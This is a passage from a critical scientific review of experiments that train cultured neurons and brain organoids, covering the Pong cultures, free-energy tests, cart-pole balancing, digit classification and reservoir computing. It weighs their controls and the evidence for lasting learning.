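The conditions also differ in more than one way. The silent condition removes both the random pulses and the burst, so it can't show which of them helped. The no-feedback condition changes the path of the ball, so the game is slightly different. The team describes this condition as open loop, but the pulses encode the ball's height relative to the paddle, so a culture that moved the paddle still changed its own input.

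The experiment had no control group that received the same feedback at times unrelated to its hits and misses. Bakkum's 2008 replay had come close to such a control. The stimulus cultures may therefore have done best simply because they received the most and the strongest stimulation. The team concedes that its conclusions are tentative because the stimulation statistics differed between conditions, and suggests delayed or decoupled feedback for future work.

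The cultures did not improve from one day to the next. The team writes that the cultures seemed to relearn the game in every session, and that this is to be expected because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. That explanation may be right, but a change that is gone by the next session could also be a temporary shift in how easily the cells fire, which is much less than learning to play Pong.

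### Why random pulses should teach anything

Artificial pulses are neither food nor pain, so it isn't obvious why a neuron should "prefer" one pattern of them to another. Friston's theory offers an answer. It starts from surprise, which has a technical meaning here:

surprise = −ln p

where p is the probability of an input according to some model of where inputs come from. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1. An input with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of about 2.1. Nobody has to feel surprised. The number only measures how improbable the input was under the model.

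An organism can't usually calculate p, because that would mean adding up every possible cause of what it senses. According to the theory it minimises something easier, called variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + error

The error is the mismatch between the system's current estimate of the hidden causes and the best estimate it could make from the same input. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, and reducing free energy limits surprise. When theorists say that neurons hold "beliefs" about these causes, they mean probabilities that an observer could in principle read from the cells' firing and connections, not anything like a thought.

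A system can lower its free energy by changing itself so that its model fits the input better, or by acting so that the input fits the model better. Friston calls the second method active inference.

The prediction about Pong follows in a few steps. The burst after a hit is always the same, so a network can come to treat it as almost certain. Give it a probability of 0.9 and a surprise of 0.1. After a miss, about 20 pulses arrive, each at one of eight electrodes chosen at random. No model can do better on average than to give each electrode a probability of one in eight, so the surprise is at least 2.1 per pulse, or about 42 for the whole four seconds. The network can learn for as long as it likes and that figure will not fall. It can only make the random pulses rarer, by missing less often. If h is the share of balls it hits, then

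average surprise per ball = h × 0.1 + (1 − h) × 42

The average falls from about 25 to about 20 as the hit rate rises from 40 to 53 per cent. A network that minimises surprise should therefore learn to hit the ball, even without a signal that hitting is good. Kagan's explanation in Scientific American was that neurons tend to repeat activity that leads to a predictable environment.

The argument is elegant and led to a training method that seems to work. It identifies which quantity should fall, but not how a flat layer of cells would learn that moving the paddle prevents the random pulses. Several quite different mechanisms could produce the same improvement.

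### The trouble with silence

The team tried to check the theory inside the cells. They could not measure the cells' surprise directly, so they used the entropy of the firing as a stand-in. Entropy is average surprise. For a group of electrodes that records a spike in a given time window with probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is certain and highest, at 1, if a spike is as likely as not. The team expected entropy to be lower during play than at rest and to jump after random feedback. Both happened, and the jump remained after they divided entropy by the number of spikes.

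The result from the silent condition fits the explanation less well. The table shows the average entropy per spike, in thousandths, before and after feedback.

| Condition | Before | After | Later rally length compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 3.02 | 4.49 | +43% |
| Silent | 2.81 | 5.23 | +21% |
| No feedback | 3.65 | 3.46 | +8% |

Silence raised the entropy more than random pulses did. If entropy stands for surprise, and cells learn in order to avoid surprise, then the cells should have learned more from silence than from random pulses, but they learned less.

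The team replies that the theory is about the entropy of the input, which the entropy of the cells' firing need not match. A silent pause is predictable, but afterwards the ball sets off in a random direction. A miss therefore still leads to more uncertainty than a hit, though less than four seconds of random pulses would. This fits the cultures' performance, which improves most where a miss brings the most unpredictable input, less where it brings silence, and least where the ball just carries on. The team adds that active inference concerns the surprise a system can expect to follow from its actions, so minimising entropy is too simple an account. They call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

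I think this reply protects the theory by discounting the measurement. The team chose the entropy of firing as their measure of surprise before looking at the silent condition. If a rise in entropy after random pulses supports the theory, a larger rise after silence should count against it. If the larger rise doesn't count against the theory, the first result wasn't much of a test.

Entropy per spike also rises when cells simply fire less. If the chance of a spike falls from 0.10 to 0.05, H falls from 0.469 to 0.286, but H per unit of firing rises from 4.7 to 5.7. Halving the firing therefore raises the measure by about a fifth, with no change in how orderly the activity is. Cells that have just lost their input may well fire less, and this might fully explain the result in the silent condition. The rise after random pulses is harder to explain by a change in firing rate, because total entropy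 and entropy per spike both went up, whereas a uniform increase in firing would raise total entropy and lower entropy per spike. But pulses scattered across the electrodes could easily scatter the firing, whether or not the cells were avoiding anything.

### Simpler accounts

In *Brain Cells Playing Pong*, Novella describes the main rival explanation, attributing to the team the speculation that predictable stimulation lets neurons form more stable connections and random stimulation disrupts them. Under this explanation, the network's activity might always be drifting from one pattern to another. If the current pattern returns the ball, a short regular burst would leave it in place or strengthen it. If the pattern misses, four seconds of strong random pulses would push the network into another pattern. Over time, the network would spend more of the session in patterns that return the ball.

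Under this account, the network neither predicts the ball nor prefers one future to another. The account also explains why the cells learned less from silence, which doesn't disrupt a bad pattern of activity. It is related to Marom's stimulus regulation principle, but that principle implies that silence after a miss should have preserved misses, so the cultures given silence should have done worse than those given no feedback. They did slightly better, though the kidney cell results are a reason not to read much into the difference.

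An even simpler account is that any stimulation changes the connections, and the altered network happens to play better. The team found that the average location of firing on the chip shifted more during play than at rest, which they call functional plasticity. But cultures at rest received no pulses, so this comparison shows that stimulation shifts activity, not that the cells learned from success. The no-feedback condition is better evidence against the account, because those cultures received the ball's position for the full session without improving. They did not receive the strong volleys, however, so this result weakens the account without ruling it out. The strongest objection is that changes unrelated to success should hurt play about as often as they help, yet average performance rose in cultures from both species.

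The team's discussion mentions stabilising and disrupting as a possible mechanism by which free energy falls, rather than as a rival explanation. This is reasonable, since a theory about what a system minimises can be true alongside a theory about how it does so. But then the scores support the free energy principle only if it predicts something that disruption alone does not. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist who works on the principle and has published with Friston, raised this point when the Pong result came out, telling Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were acting to create a predictable environment or responding to some other aspect of the signals.

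Besides being random, the pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit, lasted forty times as long, came at a twentieth of the rate and did not reach all the electrodes together. To separate the effect of randomness from the effects of these other differences, one could give cultures the same strong four-second volley after every miss. On the free energy account, the cells could learn to predict the volley, and it should gradually stop working as a punishment. On the disruption account, it should keep working as long as it was strong enough to disrupt the network. Giving weak random pulses after a miss would be the converse test.

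### A stricter test, without a game

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so finding a description proves little. The principle also needs to predict some behaviour in advance, and they set out to test whether it can.

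They returned to the task of separating two mixed signals from *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015). Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had already asked whether a culture's responses matched those of an ideal statistical observer. In 2023 they tried to forecast the learning itself. Each culture of rat neurons went through 100 sessions of 256 seconds, with about four minutes' rest after each, or some 14 hours in all. The prediction worked as follows:

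1. They recorded how the neurons responded in the first 10 sessions.
2. They fitted a simple model network to those responses, with 32 inputs and two groups of neurons, one for each hidden source.
3. They worked out a single cost that both the firing and the connection changes of such a network would minimise. They had shown earlier that this cost has the same mathematical form as free energy.
4. From the cost they derived a rule for how the connections should change, and ran it forward through sessions 11 to 100 without further data.

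The forecast connection strengths differed from those estimated from the later recordings by less than 4 per cent, and the forecast captured more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in session 100. The 4 per cent is a ratio of squared quantities, so the typical error could be up to about 20 per cent of the size of the connections, which is still good for a forecast over 90 sessions.

In Isomura and colleagues' model, a neuron's firing threshold corresponds to a prior belief about how often a source is on. The sources were on half the time, and the model failed to separate them when the researchers set its prior to 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 0.5. They then gave some cultures bicuculline, which blocks inhibition and makes neurons more excitable, and others diazepam, which does the opposite. Both drugs impaired the separation, as expected from the model. Arguably, though, almost any theory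 would predict that a network learns less well when it fires far too much or far too little.

A larger doubt is whether the forecast shows that the cells are minimising surprise in any sense beyond following the rule in step 4. That rule combines two familiar ingredients: Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, and homeostatic plasticity, which keeps activity from running away. A modeller who had never heard of free energy could write down the same rule and make the same forecast. Isomura and colleagues also rely on a theorem that any network whose firing and plasticity minimise a shared cost can be described as performing this kind of inference, so the description fits a very wide range of networks. They reply that the free-energy principle fixes the balance between the two ingredients, and that a plain Hebbian rule with the wrong balance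 can't solve the task. This is a real contribution to modelling plasticity, but it is weaker support for the claim about surprise.

The neurons in this experiment were cortical, like those in the Pong cultures, and their selectivity grew from session to session, across a hundred pauses. Cortical cells in a dish can evidently keep what they have learned for hours, so cell type is not a good explanation for the absence of long-term memory in the Pong cultures.

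This experiment was open loop, like the 2015 one, so it tests only the half of the theory in which a system adjusts its model to fit its input. Pong depends on the other half, in which a system acts to change its input, so the central question remains open. Testing that half would require fitting a model of this kind to the first minutes of play, using it to predict how the paddle would move later, and checking whether those predictions were more accurate than ones based on disruption alone. The Pong team says that the cultures' behaviour still needs to be explored with a generative model, which would be part of this test.

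## Training organoids and cultures since 2022

In the most detailed training experiment since the Pong study, mouse brain organoids steered a virtual cart to keep a pole upright. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues connected the tissue to the simulation and let a program choose which electrical pulses to deliver after poor attempts. They posted a first version of their paper, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, in December 2024, and Cell Reports published the final version in 2026. *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's own account of the work, reports that organoids reached a set standard in 46 per cent of training runs, against 4.5 per cent when the pulses were random. The improvement had disappeared after 45 minutes' rest.

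Other groups have since used feedback to make cultures sort images or produce rhythms, and one has measured the effects of repeated stimulation on organoids over a week. The significance of all this work depends on whether pulses unrelated to success would have worked as well, whether any gain lasts, and whether another laboratory has replicated the result.

### A pole on a cart

Balancing a pole on a cart, which is much like balancing a ruler on an open hand, is a standard exercise in control engineering. The pole is unstable, so small errors grow quickly and the controller has to keep correcting them. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

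Robbins and colleagues used only a handful of neurons in each organoid to run the cart. They first recorded the tissue's spontaneous firing to find active neurons. Then they sent 50 pulses to each candidate and noted which others fired within 10 milliseconds. From this map they chose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with a strong direct connection. (One electrode may pick up more than one cell, so "neuron" is approximate here.)

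The tilt of the pole, θ, set the pulse rate at the two input neurons:

pulses per second = [7 × (0.15 ± sin θ)]²

One input neuron used the plus sign and the other the minus sign. With the pole upright, each received about 1.1 pulses per second. At 16 degrees, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. (The 2024 version prints the square in a different place, but only this form gives the rates it reports.)

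Every 200 or 300 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes of the two output neurons, smoothed the counts and turned the difference into a push of up to 10 newtons left or right. After a quiet spell, a single extra spike from either neuron produced a push of 8 newtons. When the pole was nearly upright, most readings contained no new input pulse, and one stray spike could knock the pole over.

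### How the program chose the pulses

The organoids received no training pulses while they were balancing the pole. After each fall, the program compared the average duration of the last five attempts with that of the last twenty. It delivered a training pattern only if the five-attempt average was lower.

A training pattern consisted of pulses at two neurons, a few milliseconds apart, repeated ten times a second for 0.3 seconds. These neurons were separate from the input and output neurons. The program kept a value V for each option and updated it after every attempt:

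new V = V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E

R is how long the pole stayed up, in seconds. E measures how recently the program used the option. E is 1 for the option just used and, unless the program uses that option again, falls to 0.3 after the next attempt and 0.09 after the one following. The program chose each option with a probability equal to its value divided by the sum of all the values.

Suppose four options each have a value of 12. The program uses one of them, and the next attempt lasts 22 seconds. That option's value rises to 12 + 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 15, and its chance of being chosen again rises from 25 to 29 per cent. The program gradually comes to favour pulses that tend to come before long attempts. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to a score. Robbins compares it to a coach who keeps suggesting small changes.

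The team ran 38 experiments on 16 organoids, usually in 15-minute runs with 45 minutes' rest between them. They counted a run as successful if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold that the best simulated random controller beat only 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the results from the 2024 version, with success counts calculated from the percentages.

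| Training pulses | Runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 (2.3%) |
| Five neurons in random order | 68 | 3 (4.4%) |
| Pairs chosen by the program, in alternation with other conditions | 92 | 21 (22.8%) |
| Pairs chosen by the program in every run | 141 | 64 (45.4%) |

The university compared 46 per cent, from the last row, with 4.5 per cent, from the second, which exaggerates the effect of choosing the pulses well. The last row comes from separate experiments, which may have used better organoids or better-connected neurons. That could matter a lot, because across 30 experiments the strength of the direct connections measured before training accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the best performance. The team also picked new input and output neurons if no attempt in the first run lasted more than 10 seconds. It is fairer to compare 22.8 with 4.4 per cent, because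 those figures come from experiments that alternated between the conditions.

That is still a large difference, but its exact size is uncertain because the runs came from at most 16 organoids and the statistical tests treated every run as independent, as the Pong team's tests had done with sessions. In some experiments, the team also read the output every 200 milliseconds instead of every 300 and multiplied the balancing times by 1.5 to make them comparable, so a balance of 14 seconds counted as 21 and passed the threshold.

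### What the random pulses rule out

As in the trained runs, the program delivered random pulses only when performance had dropped, so their timing still carried some information about success. But the program did not choose these pulses based on which ones had worked before.

The random condition is therefore a useful test of the disruption account of the Pong result. Random pulses followed poor balancing but not better balancing, yet only 3 of 68 runs succeeded. Balancing times were only slightly longer than with no stimulation (p = 0.031). Disruption alone does not seem to be enough to balance a pole, though it might be enough for Pong, which is an easier task and used random pulses lasting four seconds instead of 0.3.

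However, the random patterns in this comparison used five neurons, while the program's patterns used two. Robbins and colleagues chose five to match earlier studies, but pairs might work better than groups of five however the neurons are selected. Testing random pairs would have settled this, as would a replay control like the one in Bakkum's 2008 experiment.

There is good evidence that the tissue itself changed during a run. The rules for encoding and decoding stayed fixed, and the program did nothing while the pole stayed up. In a representative successful run, early pushes had little relation to the pole's angle, but later ones varied smoothly with it and changed direction near the upright position. The program found the useful pulses, but the organoid's altered responses kept the pole up.

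The final paper adds a test in which a combination of two drugs, NBQX and APV, abolished the learning, according to the overview figure in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026). NBQX blocks AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory signals between neurons. APV blocks NMDA receptors, on which much plasticity depends. The result makes it unlikely that stray current or the software produced the improvement. That was a concern because, as Robbins and colleagues point out, another group has reported apparent learning in a lifeless gel connected to Pong.

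It is weaker evidence that the improvement depended on synapses changing. With both receptors blocked, input neurons can hardly excite output neurons through synapses, so the organoid could not balance the pole well even if it had already learned how. Blocking only NMDA receptors would leave more ordinary signalling intact and so test plasticity more directly.

### Why the gain disappeared

After 45 minutes' rest, the organoids were back at their starting level. Robbins describes the result as short-term learning, in that the program can consistently move an organoid from one state to another. The 2024 version also reports that the organoids were more trainable during some periods of several hours than others, with no clear upward trend in performance.

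David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, suggests that long-term learning may need more sophisticated organoids that include several of the brain regions animals use to learn. That would fit the limitations described by Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved. He points out that the tissue has no dopamine (a chemical that helps to signal reward), no body and no goals of its own. He concludes that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue. This seems right if it means that the tissue is plastic enough for others to train. The program supplied the goal of balancing the pole and kept the record of which pulses had helped.

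Missing brain regions are only one possible explanation. Isomura and colleagues' flat cortical cultures had no dopamine system, yet they kept what they had learned for hours. Those cultures received the same kind of input hundreds of times, whereas a training run here lasted 15 minutes and included a few brief patterns that kept changing. The pulses may have changed how readily the cells fired without causing lasting changes in their connections.

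Lasting change normally requires several cellular steps. Long-term potentiation, a strengthening of a synapse's response that outlasts the activity that caused it, typically starts with NMDA receptors. Its later stages depend on immediate early genes, which neurons switch on soon after strong activity. Human brain organoids form synapses with these receptors and can switch on such genes, and patterned bursts of pulses can strengthen or weaken their responses for some time.

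These are necessary parts of learning, but they do not amount to learning a task. A burst of pulses may strengthen a connection whether or not that is useful, and the genes respond to activity regardless of whether it succeeds. If the connection pushes the cart the wrong way, strengthening it makes performance worse. Similarly, Robbins and colleagues found that the same training pattern could be followed by improvement at one time and decline at another. Evidence that an organoid has learned a task must show that its behavior moved toward a goal and that this change depended on feedback about the goal. For long-term learning, the change must also last until the next day.

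### A change that lasted, in the wrong direction

Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, found a lasting effect of stimulation unrelated to any task. They placed three human organoids on chips with 4,096 electrodes. On each day of stimulation, a line of 26 or 29 electrodes delivered ten pulses, 30 seconds apart. Two organoids were stimulated on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The third, which was the same age, received its first pulses on day 7.

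On day 7 the untouched organoid responded far more strongly than the other two. Its activity after a pulse, relative to its activity beforehand, was 1,914 on the team's scale, compared with 206 and 268 for the others. About 93 per cent of the array picked up a response in the untouched organoid, and about 10 per cent in the others. Without the untouched organoid for comparison, normal development could have explained the decline in the other two.

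The repeatedly stimulated organoids could still respond well to the first pulse of the day. In one of them, that first response fell 26 per cent, from about 50,000 spikes on day 1 to 37,000 on day 7, while the average over all ten pulses fell 73 per cent, from about 32,000 to 8,500. It had mainly lost the ability to keep responding from pulse to pulse.

A single control organoid is a weak basis for comparison. The two stimulated organoids already differed more than twofold on day 1, and measurements from one of them varied sharply from day to day. Still, the gap on day 7 was seven- to ninefold, much larger than that initial difference. The pulses went through a whole line of electrodes at a nominal 100 microamperes, so gentler training may have a weaker effect.

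If the result holds up, a week of pulses can have a lasting effect on organoids, so rest does not always reset the tissue. But the effect may be a general weakening, which could hide whatever the tissue had learned or make it harder to train from one day to the next. An experiment that trains organoids for a week therefore needs a second group that receives the same pulses without any connection to success, not just a group that receives no pulses.

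### Sorting handwritten digits

In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) tried to train a flat culture of about 800,000 human neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They controlled the culture, which was in Melbourne, from Dresden through Cortical Labs' remote service. They shrank each image to a four-by-four grid and assigned each square to one stimulating electrode.

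In the first, open-loop phase, the culture received images without feedback while the team trained a software decoder to read its responses. The team then turned on feedback and stopped updating the decoder, so any further improvement would have to come from the cells or from chance. After correct and wrong classifications, the culture received pulses at the same rates and for the same durations as after hits and misses in the Pong study, but both kinds of pulse had the same strength.

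They compared several ways of turning the brightness of a square into pulses. Rate encoding used the number of pulses per second, burst encoding used the spacing of pulses within a short train, and two others used the timing of the pulses. The table shows the best session for each combination of encoding and decoding. "First response" decoding was based on which electrodes picked up the earliest spikes, and "spike counts" decoding was based on the number of spikes in successive time windows.

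| Encoding | Decoding | Sessions tried | Accuracy before feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | First response | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Rate | First response | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase within a cycle | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Delay before the first pulse | First response | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Most of the 95.6 per cent accuracy was there before the feedback began. A zero is roughly a ring and a one is a stroke, so even at 16 squares the two digits stimulate different electrodes. The decoder can tell them apart if the culture's response preserves some of that difference. Feedback could have added only the rise of 3.7 percentage points, which comes from the best of 55 sessions. If accuracy varies by a few points between sessions for other reasons, the best of so many will probably show a rise even if feedback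 has no effect.

In the other four combinations, accuracy fell after feedback began. Schottlender and colleagues suggest that an encoding has to suit the culture's dynamics and work well with the feedback. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that the cells' responses drifted until the fixed decoder no longer matched them. A session with the same fixed decoder and no feedback pulses would distinguish between these explanations.

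The choice of electrodes also mattered. With electrodes whose activity was drifting, the best accuracy with feedback was 83.3 per cent, below the 88.0 per cent measured before feedback. With four digits instead of two, accuracy with feedback was 50.6 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. All of these sessions used one culture, and the team presents the figures as evidence about that culture only. The experiment is better evidence of how much encoding matters than of feedback training the cells.

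The rationale for the feedback is also questionable, because regular pulses are predictable whatever their rate. The team describes the slow pulses that followed errors as unpredictable because their rate is far from the neurons' usual one. Unless the pulses varied in timing or location, the free energy principle gives no obvious reason why cells should learn to avoid them.

### When the readout does the learning

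In a study of cultured cortical neurons in microfluidic devices, Sono, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Online supervised learning of temporal patterns in biological neural networks*, produced regular and chaotic signals, including a sine wave that took 30 seconds to complete. They used FORCE learning, a method that trains the readout of a network and sends the result back into the network. The output at any moment is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity:

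z = φ₁r₁ + φ₂r₂ + φ₃r₃ + …

where r is the recent firing of each neuron and φ is the weight that the software gives it. The software compares z with the target, adjusts the weights at once to reduce the error, and keeps doing this as the signal unfolds. Meanwhile the system feeds z back to the culture as stimulation.

Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* describes how the culture's complex activity became structured and reproduced the target wave. The cells fired differently, but they were also receiving different input. A culture stimulated with a slow wave may well fire in slow waves without any change in its synapses.

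A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let w be the strength of the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Neuron 1 also affects the output through its weight φ₁, and the output affects neuron 2 through the stimulation, with some strength q. In a simplified linear model, the total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is

w + qφ₁

If the software changes φ₁, the loop behaves as if someone had rewired the network, even though w is the same. *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training* demonstrates this in simulation. The network's original connections stayed fixed while the method learned the output weights. Afterwards the network kept producing a 5-hertz oscillation by itself, with slight errors in its frequency and size.

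The most striking part of the Tohoku result is that, under suitable conditions, the culture keeps generating the signal after learning stops. This is not evidence of learning in the cells, because the trained weights are still in the loop and can hold what the system has learned. The signal does not yet persist reliably, either. AlphaGalileo's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* lists a more stable signal after training among the team's next aims, along with shorter feedback delays.

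Unlike the simulated neurons, real neurons have connections that can change, and hours of patterned stimulation might well change them. To test this, researchers could disconnect the feedback and send the same test pulses before and after training, with a control hour to measure drift, like the one Wagenaar and colleagues used. They could also erase the weights and train the culture again. If it then reached the target faster than an untrained culture of the same age, the cells would probably have retained some effect of the first training.

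In *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) propose reserving that name for systems in which cells and software both change measurably because of their interaction. The pole-balancing organoids come close to meeting this standard, since the program revised its values and the tissue changed its responses, at least for a few minutes. In the sine-wave work, the software certainly changed, but a change in the cells has not yet been shown.

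### Controls, retention and replication

The studies differ most in their controls. The table leaves out the drug test and the comparisons between encodings, which address other questions.

| Study | Control for feedback about success | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins and colleagues | No pulses, and randomly chosen pulses that still followed a drop in performance | Gain lost after 45 minutes' rest |
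| Schottlender and colleagues | None | No test of whether gains carried over between sessions |
| Sono and colleagues | No reward signal to control for, since the output itself is the feedback | Signal sometimes continued with the trained readout in place |
| Nadimi and colleagues | No task; one organoid without earlier stimulation | Weaker responses over a week |

None of the three studies with a task both included a control that broke the link between feedback and success and found a gain in the cells that outlasted a rest. The Pong cultures also seemed to start over in every session. Zhou and colleagues report learning in other cultures and later sessions of their grid-world experiment, but this means that the same settings worked again, not that a culture remembered what it had learned.

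No independent group appears to have published an exact replication of any of these results. The Dresden study is the closest to an outside test of the Pong feedback, since a different team applied almost the same pulses to human cortical cells. However, Cortical Labs supplied the system and the culture, so the study is only partly independent, and its evidence that feedback helped is weak.

The organoid result has better indirect support. UC Santa Cruz acknowledges that the project drew on Potter's earlier work. In both cases, a program searched for pulses that improved performance, and the best choice depended on the state of the network. Potter's group used flat cultures and a different task, so two laboratories have now reached a similar result with different tissue. This is evidence that software can steer living neurons towards a goal for a short time, but weaker evidence that the neurons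 can learn the goal without such help.

A direct replication should now be easier because Robbins et al. (2025) have released the data and code for *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, and their BrainDance software lets other laboratories run similar experiments without building their own control system. Another group could repeat the comparison with random pairs of neurons, replay successful training sequences to a second set of organoids, and test both sets again after a rest.

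## Using neurons as an untrained signal processor

In reservoir computing, researchers train only a simple program that reads the cells' response, so the cells do not have to learn. The best-known example is Brainoware, in which Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) connected a human brain organoid to such a program. The team used 240 recordings of eight people speaking, and the system identified the speaker with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing (Tozer, 2024, *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware*).

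To know what the organoid contributed, one also has to ask how well the program would have done without it.

### How a reservoir works

Two equations describe the method:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t), u(t))

y(t) = W r(t)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, and r(t) is a list of numbers describing the system's state, such as the recent spike count at each electrode. The function F turns the present state and the new input into the next state. Researchers neither design F nor know it exactly. The output y is a weighted sum of the numbers in r, with weights W. Training changes only W, and a computer can often find the best weights in a single calculation. In Zhou and colleagues' chain of functions, this means training the decoding but not the culture's response.

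A small example shows what the reservoir is for. Two electrodes each either pulse (1) or stay silent (0), and the output should be "yes" if exactly one of them pulses. Suppose a linear readout of the raw input gives the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. It then needs

- b ≤ 0 (neither pulses)
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the first pulses)
- w₂ + b > 0 (only the second pulses)
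- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both pulse)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

Three neurons now sit between the electrodes and the readout. Cell A fires when the first electrode pulses and cell B when the second does. Cell C has a high threshold and fires only if both pulse.

| First electrode | Second electrode | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
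|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A weighted sum of the three cells gives the right answer every time, even though nobody trained cell C. In a culture of thousands of randomly connected neurons, some cells will probably behave roughly like C by chance, and training W gives those cells the weight they need.

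A reservoir also needs a short memory. If the two pulses arrive one after the other through the same electrode, the present input contains only the second, so a readout can detect the first only from activity that persists in the cells. That activity must eventually die away, or old inputs would build up and obscure new ones.

These requirements are easy to meet. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* notes that in theory any physical system can serve as a reservoir if its response is nonlinear, has many dimensions and fades with time. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, list reservoirs made from buckets of water, soft robot bodies and optical devices. They also point out that because nobody adapts F to the task, a reservoir may have to be much larger than a trained network to reach the same accuracy.

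### What the cells have to beat

The cells can't add information about the input beyond what the pulses carry. They can make that information easier for a simple readout to use, but they also lose some of it because they are noisy. A score above chance therefore shows only that some of the information survived. To find out whether the cells helped, researchers have to apply the same readout to the raw input and compare the scores. They can also replace the cells with a simple artificial reservoir to test whether living neurons do anything that a random simulated network would not.

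Speech tasks need particular care because software normally splits the sound into frequency channels before it reaches the reservoir, and that step can account for much of the recognition accuracy. *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task in the framework* checks for this by running a standard spoken-digit test twice, once through a neural network and once with the filtered sound going directly to the readout.

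### From one speaker to another

One study of living neurons did find an advantage over the raw input. In *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing* (2022), Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues grew rat cortical neurons in four small squares joined by thin lines, to imitate the modular wiring of a brain. They gave the neurons a gene that makes them fire in response to red light. They split recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into 17 frequency channels and shone each channel on a different neuron, with a wider spot for a stronger signal. They tracked the activity of 60 neurons with a fluorescent dye. Each network received 20 presentations, 14 to train the readout and 6 to test it.

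The readout was right 82.8 per cent of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on the same speaker. When they trained it on a woman's voice and tested it on a man's, or the reverse, its average accuracy across 16 networks fell to 64.1 per cent. On this test, a readout trained directly on the light patterns fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The living networks' average is about 3.7 standard errors above chance, so it is unlikely to be luck.

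The neurons seem to have helped by blurring the input. The average distance between two presentations of the same class was 0.20 in the light patterns and 0.82 in the neurons' responses, while the distance between presentations of different classes fell from 1.76 to 0.98. This makes the classes harder to tell apart, but a readout of the unblurred input can rely on details of one voice that don't help with the next. Sumi and colleagues suggest that noise in the neurons works like data augmentation, the common practice of training a program on deliberately distorted copies of its data. If so, software could add similar noise to the raw input without any neurons, and it would be more impressive if the neurons beat that baseline.

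The test was also narrow. It used two words and two speakers, and repeated the same light pattern for each word. When the speaker stayed the same, the variation came from the neurons rather than from how people say "zero". Each network had six test presentations, so its score could only move in steps of 17 percentage points. In the main single-speaker test, the networks' scores ranged from 17 to 100 per cent.

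The more modular networks did better. Five of the six with the most clearly separate groups of neurons scored 100 per cent. The modular layout reduces network-wide bursts, which give a readout little usable information.

The team measured memory separately by training the readout to reproduce a pulse after a delay. Some trace of the pulse remained for about a second, and they compare this memory with that of water in a bucket. In the journal version, Sumi and colleagues report several hundred milliseconds. The dye may account for part of even this shorter time, since its glow fades more slowly than the firing that causes it.

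### Braille letters

Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, report the raw-input baseline in full. They slid a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions and turned four features of each region into the number, strength, length and delay of the pulses at one electrode. The organoids belonged to FinalSpark, which offers remote access to living tissue. Each was about half a millimetre across and sat on eight electrodes. The researchers then used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to identify the letter from the spike counts at those electrodes.

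Single organoids scored between 57 and 67 per cent, and three together scored 83 per cent, compared with 3.85 per cent for guessing. The same classifier scored 82 per cent when given the pulse settings directly. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information, and it took three to recover it.

Liu and colleagues accept that the pulses already contained most of what the classifier needed. They argue that the benefit of the organoids is resistance to noise, citing tests in which they corrupted half of the channels.

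| Corruption | Three organoids | Pulse settings without organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 55% |
| Uniform noise | 82% | 67% |
| Missing values | 72% | 59% |
| Outliers | 68% | 65% |

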